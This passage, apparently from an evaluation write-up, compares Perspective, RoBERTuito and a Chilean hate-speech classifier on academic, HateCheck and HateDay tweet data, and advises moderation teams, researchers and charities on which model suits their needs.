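| Perspective | 50.9 ± 1.1 | 96.0 ± 0.5 | 34.1 ± 6.2 |

The two systems learned from different labelled data, so the table can't show which kind of pretraining is better. It can still help someone choose between them.

The last column matters most for a team that reviews live tweets. Suppose 7,000 of a million tweets are hateful, and the team wants to catch half of the hateful ones. If each system's precision at that point equalled its average precision, the team would have to read about 10,000 tweets with Perspective and 43,000 with RoBERTuito. Actual precision changes as the team reads down the ranking, so the team should measure it on its own sample, but a fourfold difference is large enough to make Perspective the clear first choice.

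A researcher who wants to extend an existing academic dataset instead aims to reproduce its labels on posts collected in the same way, so RoBERTuito's lead of almost 22 points on academic data is relevant. But the merged Spanish collection may include posts RoBERTuito was trained on, so the researcher should remove any overlap and retest both models before relying on that lead.

A charity that wants to avoid flagging people who argue against hate should look only at the scores on HateCheck's counter-speech cases, because Perspective's higher overall score doesn't guarantee that it does better on those cases.

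Some organisations can't send private messages to an outside service, which rules out Perspective. They can run RoBERTuito on their own computers, as well as a Chilean classifier that *HateDay* also tested. The Chilean classifier scored lower than RoBERTuito on academic data (54.9) and HateCheck (82.3) but higher on the day's tweets (11.6 ± 3.3). The two models' intervals for the tweets overlap, so an organisation would need a paired comparison, preferably on a sample of its own messages, before choosing the Chilean model.
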